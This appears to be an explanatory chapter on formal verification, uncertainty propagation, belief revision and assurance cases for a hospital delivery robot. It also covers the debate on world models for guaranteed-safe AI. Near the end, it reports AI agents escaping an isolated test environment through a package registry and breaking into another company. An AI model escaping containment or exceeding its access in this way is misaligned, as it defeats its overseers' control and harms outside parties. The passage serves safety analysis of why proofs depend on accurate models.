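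If the search finds no shortcuts, a system like DeepProbLog that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended facts. This assumes that the rules are right, each image determines its facts, and the data are unlimited. Real systems make some errors, and these can be more common in the facts than in the answers. For sums of two digits, the known bound on errors in the facts grows with the square root of the error in the answers. Ignoring a constant factor, this bound allows a system that gets 1% of sums wrong to misread up to 10% of digits.

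For the fire doors, a few labelled pictures are enough to show whether the network has swapped "open" and "closed". If it has, the engineers can switch the names back. Measuring how often the network misjudges a door takes hundreds more pictures. Renaming cannot fix a network that has learned to give people and beds the same label because the robot had to wait for both.

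## Carrying error and contradiction through a deduction

Tests of the camera, the translations and the order table give the hospital an error rate for each premise. The hospital also needs an error rate for `MayEnter`, which the robot deduces from all the premises. If the deduction is valid, that rate is at most the sum of the premises' error rates. This upper limit becomes useless when a proof has too many uncertain premises, and misleading when two premises contradict each other.

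### Adding up the errors

Define the *uncertainty* of a statement φ, written u(φ), as the probability that φ is false. Suppose that the premises φ₁, …, φₙ entail ψ. Whenever ψ is false, at least one premise is false too, because true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. That gives the left-hand inequality below. The right-hand one holds because adding the separate probabilities counts any overlap between the errors more than once:

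> u(ψ) ≤ P(at least one premise is false) ≤ u(φ₁) + … + u(φₙ)

Suppose `Clear` is false on 1% of the occasions when the robot relies on it, `Allowed` on 3% and `Current` on 0.1%, and the rule is certain. These error rates add up to 4.1%, so `MayEnter` is true at least 95.9% of the time, however the errors depend on one another. In the worst case, no two errors fall on the same trip and no other rule permits entry. Over 1,000 trips, there is then a person in the corridor on 10, a mistranslated instruction on 30 and a cancelled order on 1, so the robot is wrong 41 times. If the errors were independent, all three premises would be true 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.999 ≈ 95.93% of the time, so assuming independence barely raises the bound here.

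Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add a partial converse to this bound. If the conclusion depends on every premise, its uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 100% if the sum is larger. Tightening the bound therefore requires knowing more about the premises than their separate error rates.

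The camera's figure in the sum must be the share of its "clear" reports that are wrong, not its miss rate. The rule also needs a figure if its author may have made a mistake. Adams and Levine leave out conditionals whose probability is a conditional probability, but the arrow in Lean is simpler, and the rule is false only when all three conditions hold and entry is still forbidden. The rule's uncertainty is therefore no greater than the share of cases where entry is forbidden among those that meet all three conditions, so engineers can safely add that share to the sum.

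*Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that one can in principle move all the uncertainty of an argument into its premises, but objects that people do not argue this way. A robot with a proof checker has to put all the uncertainty in the premises, because the checker's kernel accepts no uncertain steps.

Doty (2026), in *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic*, proved in Isabelle that a conclusion follows from its premises in classical propositional logic exactly when, for every assignment of probabilities, its uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the conclusion does not follow, some situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. If that situation has a probability of 1, the premises' uncertainties add up to 0 while the conclusion's is 1, which breaks the bound. Doty credits the theorem to the philosopher Patrick Suppes.

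### A hundred premises at 99%

Suppose the hospital wants to lock a wing at night once cameras have reported all 100 of its rooms empty, and each report is right 99% of the time. The 100 uncertainties of 1% each add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion that the wing is empty. If the errors are independent, all 100 reports are right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

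The bound of zero can be reached. If exactly one patient hides in a randomly chosen room every night and the camera there misses him, each room's report is right on 99 nights out of 100, but the wing is never empty.

This is the structure of the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every statement that is at least 99% probable accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these statements entail that every ticket will lose. But the person also accepts that one ticket will win, since that is certain, so the accepted statements contradict each other.

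David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965, concerns an author who believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. If the book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% certain, the author is right, because the chance of at least one error is about 63%. In the lottery, one of the statements must be false, whereas the author's claims could all be true. In both cases, each premise can be probable enough to accept while a conclusion that depends on all of them is not. With just two premises, each 99% certain, a conclusion that follows from both is guaranteed only to be at least 98% certain.

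### Three ways to limit the damage

Kyburg himself responded by giving up closure under conjunction, the principle that anyone who accepts A and accepts B should also accept "A and B". The hospital could then accept each room report without accepting that the wing is empty. Deductions from a single premise remain safe, since the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. But the robot's proof of `MayEnter` uses `And.intro` twice to join its three premises, and Lean's kernel cannot make that step depend on a threshold, so a program outside the kernel would have to approve each joint conclusion.

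That program could attach a probability to every conclusion. Adams and Levine show that the best guaranteed bound can be found by *linear programming*, which means maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits. This bound can be much better than the sum of the premises' error probabilities when a conclusion does not need every premise. For example, the 100 room reports contain one error per night on average, so ten or more errors can occur on at most a tenth of nights. The hospital can therefore be at least 90% sure that more than 90 rooms are empty, which is enough for planning the cleaning but not for locking the doors.

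Extra premises can also make a conclusion seem more reliable than it is. Suppose three cameras watch the corridor, each gives the wrong answer 3% of the time, and the robot follows the majority. Adams and Levine's upper bound on the majority's error rate is 4.5%, one and a half times that of a single camera. In the worst case, each pair of cameras fails together on 15 of 1,000 occasions, so each camera is wrong 30 times but the majority is wrong 45 times. If the cameras fail independently, the majority is wrong only 0.26% of the time. The whole benefit of voting therefore comes from the assumption of independence, which Adams and Levine call *inductive* because logic cannot supply it. That assumption is doubtful here, because a patient in a grey gown who is hard for one camera to see is probably hard for all three to see.

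Exact calculation can take a lot of computing time. In *A Sound and Complete Calculus for Probability Inequalities* (2026), Doty gives a proof system, checked in Isabelle, for deriving every inequality between sums of probabilities that always holds. The proof uses a form of MaxSAT, the problem of making as many formulas as possible true at once, for which nobody knows a fast general method. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter discuss how, in several common forms of argument, more premises leave a wider range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

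The simplest solution is to limit the total uncertainty of the premises in a proof. If the hospital requires 95% certainty, a program can read the list of axioms behind each proof, add up their error rates and reject any proof whose total exceeds 5%. Each premise counts once, however often the proof uses it. The robot's proof passes at 4.1%, but another premise with a 1% error rate would bring the total to 5.1%, above the limit. Adams and Levine put the general limit at 1/ε premises, each with uncertainty ε, although with exactly 1/ε premises the guaranteed certainty is already zero.

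Such a budget is probably the best choice for the corridor door, because the proof is short and the sum is easy to audit. However, it covers only one decision at a time. Over 100 trips, at most 4.1 entries are wrong on average, but the bound gives no guarantee that all 100 were right. Frameworks that combine evidence about a whole system, such as ScenicProver, need explicit rules for claims that cover many decisions. Someone should walk through the wing's rooms before locking it.

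### From one contradiction to any conclusion

Suppose the hospital adds a heat sensor to the corridor. One evening the camera reports nobody and the heat sensor detects a person, so the software asserts both `Clear` and `¬Clear`. Let X be any statement at all, such as "the robot may enter the operating theatre". Classical logic proves it in three lines:

> 1. Clear (from the camera)
> 2. Clear ∨ X (from line 1, since "A or B" is true if A is)
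> 3. X (from line 2 and the heat sensor's ¬Clear, which rules out the other option)

Premises that entail both a statement and its negation entail everything. Logicians call this *explosion*, and *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2026) includes an Isabelle proof of this general form. Lean's `absurd`, which made the vacuous theorem `enter_if_called` provable, relies on the same principle.

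Explosion also makes the sum of error rates misleading. `Clear` and `¬Clear` cannot both be true, so their uncertainties add up to exactly 100%, and the correct lower bound on the certainty of X is zero. But if tests found error rates of 1% for the camera and 2% for the heat sensor, software that adds these figures would calculate at least 97% certainty that the robot may enter the operating theatre. The figures are averages over all the devices' reports, and they cannot both apply when the devices disagree. The software therefore has to check that the premises are consistent before adding their error rates.

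### What a consistency check can catch

An SMT solver can check the premises for consistency, and many solvers can also return a small group of premises that conflict. For the two sensors, this group is `camera` and `heat`. The solver finds the conflict only if the formulas use the same vocabulary. If the heat sensor's premise is `WarmBody` and no rule connects a warm body with an occupied corridor, the solver finds no conflict.

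Consistent premises can all be false. Suppose the patient is sitting in the corridor, the instruction sheet forbids entry, and the ward has cancelled the order by telephone. `Clear`, `Allowed` and `Current` are then all false, but they pass the check because they could all be true together. VeriCoT's consistency check has the same limit, and it also favours whatever the system accepted first.

This kind of check is more useful when several sources report on the same fact. With only one camera, almost nothing could contradict `Clear`. The heat sensor reveals some of the camera's mistakes as contradictions, even before anyone decides which device to trust.

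### Refusing, ranking and containing

The safest response at the door is to conclude nothing from the conflicting premises. The robot waits, and the software alerts a nurse. The software can still accept a proof about corridor 12 that uses neither `camera` nor `heat`, so the contradiction need not stop the robot everywhere. But one broken heat sensor can then keep the robot out of corridor 7 until someone repairs it.

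When premises contradict each other, engineers can also rank the sources in advance and drop the lower-ranked premise. If an agent is deciding whether to enter a space, it makes sense to rank reports by their content as well as by the device they come from. A report that someone is present should outrank a report that nobody is, because a false alarm only causes a delay. The ranking is itself a premise and can be wrong. The opposite ranking might suit a robot that must leave a corridor quickly and needs to know whether its way out is blocked.

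*Paraconsistent* logics keep both premises but prevent explosion. In Graham Priest's *logic of paradox*, for example, a statement may be true, false or both. If `Clear` is both, then "`Clear` or X" and `¬Clear` are both true, but X may still be false, so line 3 of the derivation is no longer valid. But the robot's rule depends on the same kind of step. Classical logic treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so inferring B from A also means ruling out one option of an "or". A robot that used this logic would need a separate "if … then" with its own rules.

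Lean and Isabelle have no built-in paraconsistent logic, so users have to embed one. David Fuenmayor's *Topological semantics for paraconsistent and paracomplete logics* has been in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection of Isabelle developments, since December 2020. Engineers can get part of the benefit without a new logic by having the robot reason about *evidence* for `Clear`, as EG-VAR does, but the difficulty returns when the robot has to make a decision from that evidence.

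### Revising beliefs by the AGM postulates

When a new belief contradicts old ones, an agent can give up enough of the old ones to restore consistency instead of tolerating the contradiction. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes, AGM, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM and the theories developed from it still form the core of the field.

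The theory starts from a set K that contains all the agent's beliefs and everything that follows from them. K + φ is the result of adding φ and drawing all the consequences. K ÷ φ is a *contraction*, which removes φ, and K ∗ φ is a *revision*, which adds φ while keeping the beliefs consistent. A revision has to satisfy six basic postulates:

- K ∗ φ contains everything that follows from it.
- K ∗ φ contains φ.
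- K ∗ φ contains nothing that is not in K + φ.
- If K does not contain ¬φ, then K ∗ φ contains everything in K + φ.
- K ∗ φ is consistent, unless φ contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent statements lead to the same revision.

Two equations connect the operations. The *Levi identity* defines revision as removing the opposite belief and then adding the new one, and the *Harper identity* defines contraction in terms of revision:

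> K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ
>
> K ÷ φ = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬φ)

Fouillard and colleagues formalised this theory in Isabelle and proved that if either operation satisfies its postulates, the operation these equations define from it does too. One way to remove φ from K is to form all the largest subsets of K that do not entail φ, select some of them, and keep only the beliefs that the selected subsets share. They also proved the central theorem of the 1985 paper, that in a classical logic where every proof uses finitely many premises, the contractions built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six postulates for contraction.

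The postulates leave the selection open, and the choice greatly affects what the robot believes. Suppose it believes `Clear`, `Allowed` and `Current`, and therefore `MayEnter`, when the heat sensor detects a person. Revising by `¬Clear` removes `Clear`. But `MayEnter` is also in K, and some of the largest subsets of K that do not entail `Clear` still contain `MayEnter`. If the software selects only those subsets, the robot believes both that someone is in the corridor and that it may enter, without violating any postulate. If the software selects all the subsets instead, the robot loses too much. Fouillard and colleagues proved that only the consequences of the new information then remain, so the robot also loses the belief that its order is current.

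Two of AGM's postulates are questionable for a robot with sensors. One requires a revision to accept the new statement, even if it comes from a broken sensor. Bonanno argues in *Supposing versus learning* that one can view AGM as a theory of supposing something is true rather than learning it. On that reading, accepting the statement makes sense, for instance when the robot works out what to do if someone steps into the corridor.

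The other is a postulate for contraction called *recovery*, which says that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose the camera identifies a nurse in the corridor, so the robot believes that a nurse is there and therefore that a person is. A technician finds that the camera was misaligned, and the software removes the belief that a person is there. If the heat sensor then detects a person, recovery makes the robot believe again that a nurse is there, although its only evidence for that came from the misaligned camera.

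### Withdrawing what depended on a failed premise

Both examples go wrong because K does not record why the robot believes anything. Gärdenfors proposed to guide revisions by *epistemic entrenchment*, which ranks statements by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives the condition that connects this ranking with contraction. When the robot gives up `Clear`, it keeps `MayEnter` exactly if "`Clear` or `MayEnter`" ranks higher than `Clear`. To make the robot drop `MayEnter` along with `Clear`, engineers would have to rank that odd compound statement correctly, and do the same with the compound for every other pair of beliefs. It is easier to record that `MayEnter` came from `Clear`.

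Doyle's *truth maintenance system*, which he introduced in 1979 and later called a reason maintenance system, stores such records. Each *reason* has a list of statements that the agent must believe, a list that it must not believe, and a conclusion. The robot's reasons could include these:

| Must believe | Must not believe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports "clear" | The heat sensor detects someone | `Clear` |
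| The status is "open"; the order is under thirty minutes old | | `Current` |
| A nurse has confirmed the order | | `Current` |
| `Clear`, `Allowed`, `Current` | | `MayEnter` |

The system keeps a conclusion only while a chain of reasons connects it to basic premises. When the order is more than thirty minutes old, the reason in the second row no longer applies. If a nurse has confirmed the order, the system keeps `Current`. Otherwise `Current` has no reason left, so the system withdraws it along with `MayEnter`, which depends on it. When the heat sensor detects someone, the system withdraws `Clear` and `MayEnter`. No contradiction arises, because the top row already ranks the two devices.

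The chain of support must not be circular. Suppose one robot concludes from a camera report that a corridor is clear and tells a second robot, which later repeats this to the first. If the camera report turns out to be wrong, the robots must drop both beliefs, because the beliefs now have only each other as support.

When some beliefs are held only because others are absent, more than one set of beliefs can be consistent. If the robot trusts the camera unless it trusts the heat sensor, and trusts the heat sensor unless it trusts the camera, it can consistently trust either one. The software then has to choose between them, and Doyle's system tries to change as few beliefs as possible.

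Doyle also points out that, contrary to a common claim, the system does not ensure that beliefs are consistent. It does not interpret the statements, so another program, such as a solver, has to identify which combinations are contradictory. A separate procedure then traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one. It withdraws only assumptions that rest on the absence of some other belief, so a contradiction that follows entirely from basic premises remains.

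If a robot proves every conclusion it draws, its software can save the list of axioms from `#print axioms` with each conclusion. According to Doyle, critics objected to recording the reasons for beliefs because people rarely remember them and storing them takes too many resources, but neither objection matters much for a robot that already has the proofs. If the camera slipped at 14:00, the software can withdraw every conclusion that used a camera premise from after that time, provided each premise's name includes the device and the time. The software should then search for other proofs of the withdrawn conclusions, since each list covers only one proof and the conclusions may still be true.

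Premises that go out of date need an expiry time, since an axiom in a Lean file never expires by itself. A conclusion should expire as soon as any of its premises does. If a camera reading is valid for two seconds and an order for thirty minutes, then `MayEnter`, which is derived from both, is valid for at most two seconds.

The list also omits anything the premises share that does not appear in the proof. If a nurse confirms `Current` by reading the same order table as the robot, an unrecorded cancellation by telephone misleads them both. The software would treat her confirmation as a separate reason and keep `Current` after a fault in the database, even though the confirmation came from that database. Engineers have to find such connections by asking how each source gets its information.

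## Putting the whole case together, and how far it can reach

The hospital now has proofs about the robot's reasoning, test results for its premises, and assumptions that nobody has tested. Before the robot starts work, the safety officer needs to see how these support the claim that it enters a corridor only when it should. Engineers set this out in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system meets a requirement, with the evidence for each step. Manufacturers already use such cases to certify aircraft and defence systems.

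### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that builds assurance cases for systems with learned components. It works as follows:

1. Engineers split the system into components, such as perception, control and brakes, and state what each one receives and passes on.
2. They give each component a *contract*, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The component meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.
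3. They support each contract with a Lean proof, with simulated tests, or by declaring it as an assumption.
4. The tool combines the contracts. If it cannot show automatically that the result implies the requirement for the whole system, the engineers supply a Lean proof.
5. The tool prints the case as a tree that shows the evidence behind each claim.

Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that the contract holds during a run, and a confidence c in that bound. A confidence of 99.9% means that if the engineers repeated the tests many times, at least 99.9% of the resulting bounds would be true. An accepted proof gives p = 1. For tests, the tool fixes the number of simulations in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good can make the bound too high. For a declared assumption, the engineers enter p and c themselves.

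Two contracts with bounds p₁ and p₂ then combine like this:

> p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c = c₁ · c₂

The formula for p adds up error rates, as the bound for the robot's deduction did, so it holds however the components' failures overlap. The formula for c requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, meaning that an unlucky sample in one test does not make one in the other more likely. Without independence, c₁ + c₂ − 1 is still a safe value for c, and for two confidences of 99.9% both formulas give about 99.8%. A flaw in the simulator is more serious, because it can make both bounds wrong and neither formula allows for it.

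Another rule, which Vin and colleagues call *weak merge*, splits the evidence by conditions. Let A be a condition such as dry weather, and let p₁ and p₂ be the bounds when A holds and when it does not:

> p = p₁ · P(A) + p₂ · (1 − P(A))

If a proof covers every run in which A holds, then p₁ = 1, and the engineers can spend all their testing time on the other runs.

### Emergency braking and a drone

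In the first of two case studies, a simulated car has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres for the radar when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the same for the laser when there is no rain or snow. If the radar and laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera's reading. Both guarantees apply in 35% of the conditions, so only the other 65% need tests. A Lean proof shows that the software brakes fully when the measured distance is too short, and Vin and colleagues explicitly assume that the brakes have a 99% chance of working as specified.

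The second study concerns a drone that flies along a wall and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Both studies used eight hours of simulation for each method:

| Study | Baseline | With proofs and sensor guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
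| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the car, the tests and sensor guarantees gave a bound of 95.59% for perception, so the combined bound is 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. In the braking study, the baseline tests only perception, under all conditions, and uses the same proofs and assumptions for everything else, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the whole system. The three-point gain over the baseline therefore comes from the sensor guarantees. A test of the whole car might have given a higher bound than either method, since a distance error of 0.2 metres does not necessarily bring the car too close.

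The two braking results also contradict each other. In the baseline run, the measured distance was off by more than 0.1 metres in 220 of the 3,594 simulations that counted. Perception was accurate in the other 93.9%, and the upper end of the 99.9% confidence interval is about 95.2%. The other method gives a lower bound of 95.59% for the same component in the same scenario. Outside the guaranteed conditions, perception failed in 5.4% of simulations. If it never failed inside them, the overall failure rate would be about 3.5%, but it was 6.1% in the baseline run. Perhaps the two runs used different settings, or one of the simulated sensors sometimes breaks the guarantee that the case assumes for it. If a sensor does, the 94.59% figure depends on a false premise, and no proof in the case would reveal it.

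The drone's figures are consistent. A proof covers the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and little wind, under assumptions about how accurately the drone estimates its position and responds to commands. In the other scenes, 1,738 simulations produced no failures, which gives a bound of 99.60%. The combined bound is therefore 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.996 ≈ 0.998. The baseline, which here does test the whole drone, also produced no failures in 1,752 simulations. The combined bound is higher because the proof covers extra scenes, not because the drone flew differently.

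Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, although the two studies are similarly complex. ScenicProver generates each theorem's statement from the contracts, so a language model cannot replace the theorem with an easier one.

Both guarantees cover only the simulated system, which used no trained network. The car's "camera" reading is the true distance plus random noise. The braking guarantee also assumes that the car in front never slows down faster than the car behind can brake, so it does not cover a case where the front car hits a wall and stops instantly.

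### The robot's assurance case

The hospital requires that the robot enter corridor 7 only when the corridor is empty, the instruction sheet allows entry and the ward still wants the delivery. Suppose testers measured the error rates for `Clear`, `Allowed` and `Current` by following the robot on 1,000 trips in which it asserted all three.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `MayEnter` follows from the rule and the three premises | Proved | Lean checks a proof on every trip |
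| The robot drives in only after Lean accepts that proof | Proved | Verification of the robot's program |
| Lean accepts only valid proofs | Assumed | Two independent kernels agree |
| When the software asserts `Clear`, the corridor is empty | Measured | 10 errors in 1,000 trips |
| When it asserts `Allowed`, the instruction sheet allows entry | Measured | 30 errors in 1,000 trips |
| When it asserts `Current`, the ward still wants the delivery | Measured | 1 error in 1,000 trips |
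| The rule lists every condition for entry | Assumed | The ward manager approved it |
| Nobody walks in between the last camera reading and the robot's entry | Assumed | The robot reads the camera just before it moves |
| The motors and brakes obey the software | Assumed | The supplier's specification |
| Future trips resemble the tested ones | Assumed | Same ward, same hours |

At 99% confidence each, the counts show that `Clear` is true on at least 98.0% of such trips, `Allowed` on at least 95.5% and `Current` on at least 99.3%. Together they give

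> 98.0% + 95.5% + 99.3% − 200% = 92.8%

with a confidence of 97%. The observed error rates add up to only 4.1%, which is within the hospital's limit of 5%, but 1,000 trips are too few to show that the true rates are within it. With 10,000 trips and the same error rates, the bound would be 95.1%. Either figure holds only if every assumed line is true. An engineer who doubts one of those lines should measure it.

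All three counts come from the same trips, so the hospital can get a better bound by counting the trips with at least one error. There are at most 41 such trips, which gives a bound of 94.2% with 99% confidence. Splitting a system into parts therefore does not by itself improve the result, but it helps when engineers can prove something about one part, as in the drone study, or when they replace one part and want to keep the evidence for the others.

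### What to redo after retraining

Suppose the supplier retrains the image classifier. The Lean proofs remain valid, because they mention `Clear` but not the network behind it. The translated instructions and the meaning of "open" in the order table also stay the same. The hospital has to:

1. count the camera's errors again, on trips whose images the supplier did not use for training;
2. check the threshold that turns a low score into `Clear`;
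3. repeat any robustness proofs and recalibrate any sets of predicted answers, since both belong to the old network;
4. check on labelled images that the "occupied" output still responds to people and not, for instance, to beds;
5. confirm that the new network is fast enough for the last reading before entry;
6. recalculate the total.

The old counts for `Allowed` and `Current` may also need checking. If the new network gives fewer false alarms, the robot will enter more often at busy times, when wards may be more likely to cancel orders by telephone.

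Repeated retraining also weakens the statistical evidence. If the supplier submits ten unsuitable networks in turn and the hospital tests each at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one passes can be nearly 10%. The hospital should therefore record every attempt, including the failures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping versions of each contract that match the versions of the model, its training data and its operating conditions. The safety officer can then see which network was tested.

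### Models of the world as premises

An assurance case also depends on a description of the world outside the software, which in ScenicProver is the simulator. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions can ever support strong guarantees about physical events.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. They consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems, because testers can miss failures that an adversary later finds. Dalrymple worked on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up the Safeguarded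 AI programme to develop them.

The robot's world model could be quite simple. Suppose the camera covers 10 metres of corridor in each direction and the robot needs 4 seconds to reach a side bay. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a person outside the camera's view can cover at most 8 metres in that time, so the robot will be out of the way first. The proof covers every path a person might take without predicting any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict precisely. But the speed limit is a premise of the proof, so the proof does not apply to a child who runs at 4 metres per second and can cover 16 metres in the same time.

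Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no model. A black-box simulator learned from data is level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is level 4. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The speed limit would be level 3 if experts had checked it.

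They also allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then

> P(the system is safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 90.5% for 100 steps but only 36.8% for 1,000. The formula holds only if the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε. If ε limits only each step's overall chance of error, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps.

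Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple sensors and chips, prove from physics that they meet their specifications, and combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own. They would also derive world models from physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

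### The objection that the world cannot be specified

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this approach will not produce strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, and existing guarantees cover software rather than the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to check that software flaws would not make the Perseverance lander fail during its descent to Mars. The check did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

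Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. Google's researchers needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

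A reader who replied to Dickson's post objected that the proposals were narrower than this. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper contains both narrow and broad aims. A narrow one is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could prove that its software rejects every sequence on a list, because that only involves comparing text. A broad one is to reject any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen, using a model that relates molecular structure to disease. Dickson's argument hardly affects the narrow aim but is strong against the broad one. The robot's speed limit is closer to the narrow aim, since the proof about the side bay needs no model of a patient's body.

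### How anyone could know that a model is accurate

The two sides are closer than they seem. Dickson considers it reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong with some probability ε. The main question is how to show that ε is small. A proof inside the model cannot show this, so it takes observation, often a lot of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of safe driving without intervention would show that a car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing, so the confidence is only 63%. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without a failure. A hospital can observe enough people in a corridor to test a speed limit, but nobody can collect such data about a virus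 that does not exist yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, but this does not follow. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a system is safe only if no exploit exists. An AI system's world model could be good enough to find one way to cause harm and still be too incomplete to rule out all the others.

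Kang and Kim use the example of the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together weaknesses that no test had covered. They left through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. Kang and Kim point out that a proof can cover every possible run, which tests cannot, but that it still depends on its trusted base, which includes the match between the formal model and the deployed system. If the model had left out the route through the registry, a proof about it would not have prevented the escape. Engineers cannot assume that the model matches the system, because an adversary will look for places where it doesn't.

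Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position, supporting formal verification as one of several methods while criticising papers that claim too much for it.

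Since 2024, proofs have become much easier to write, as the drone study shows, but this has not made world models more accurate. Dickson expected that advances in AI would not greatly improve such models until it was too late. Claude Code's proofs do not refute him, because they take the drone's sensor limits and its response to wind as given. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a program extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and turned it into ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. They could do this because addition has an exact definition, but there is no such definition for "a person is in the corridor".

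Recent proposals focus on detecting when a model is wrong. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests that agents learn their world models, measure the models' errors and update the guarantees as new data arrive. In one of his examples, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the route is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and notes that current methods for estimating a model's error often assume the data do not change or the agent has already explored everywhere.

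Zheng and colleagues similarly want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and a simple, verified controller to take over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor and a backup system, and suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it has to stop unless it passes verification again.

The hospital could do the same with its speed limit. If the camera records someone moving faster than 2 metres per second, the software can withdraw the rule, and the robot can stay out of the corridor whenever children are visiting. But the camera cannot record people it fails to detect, so the hospital also needs a heat sensor, or nurses who report when the robot nearly hits someone.
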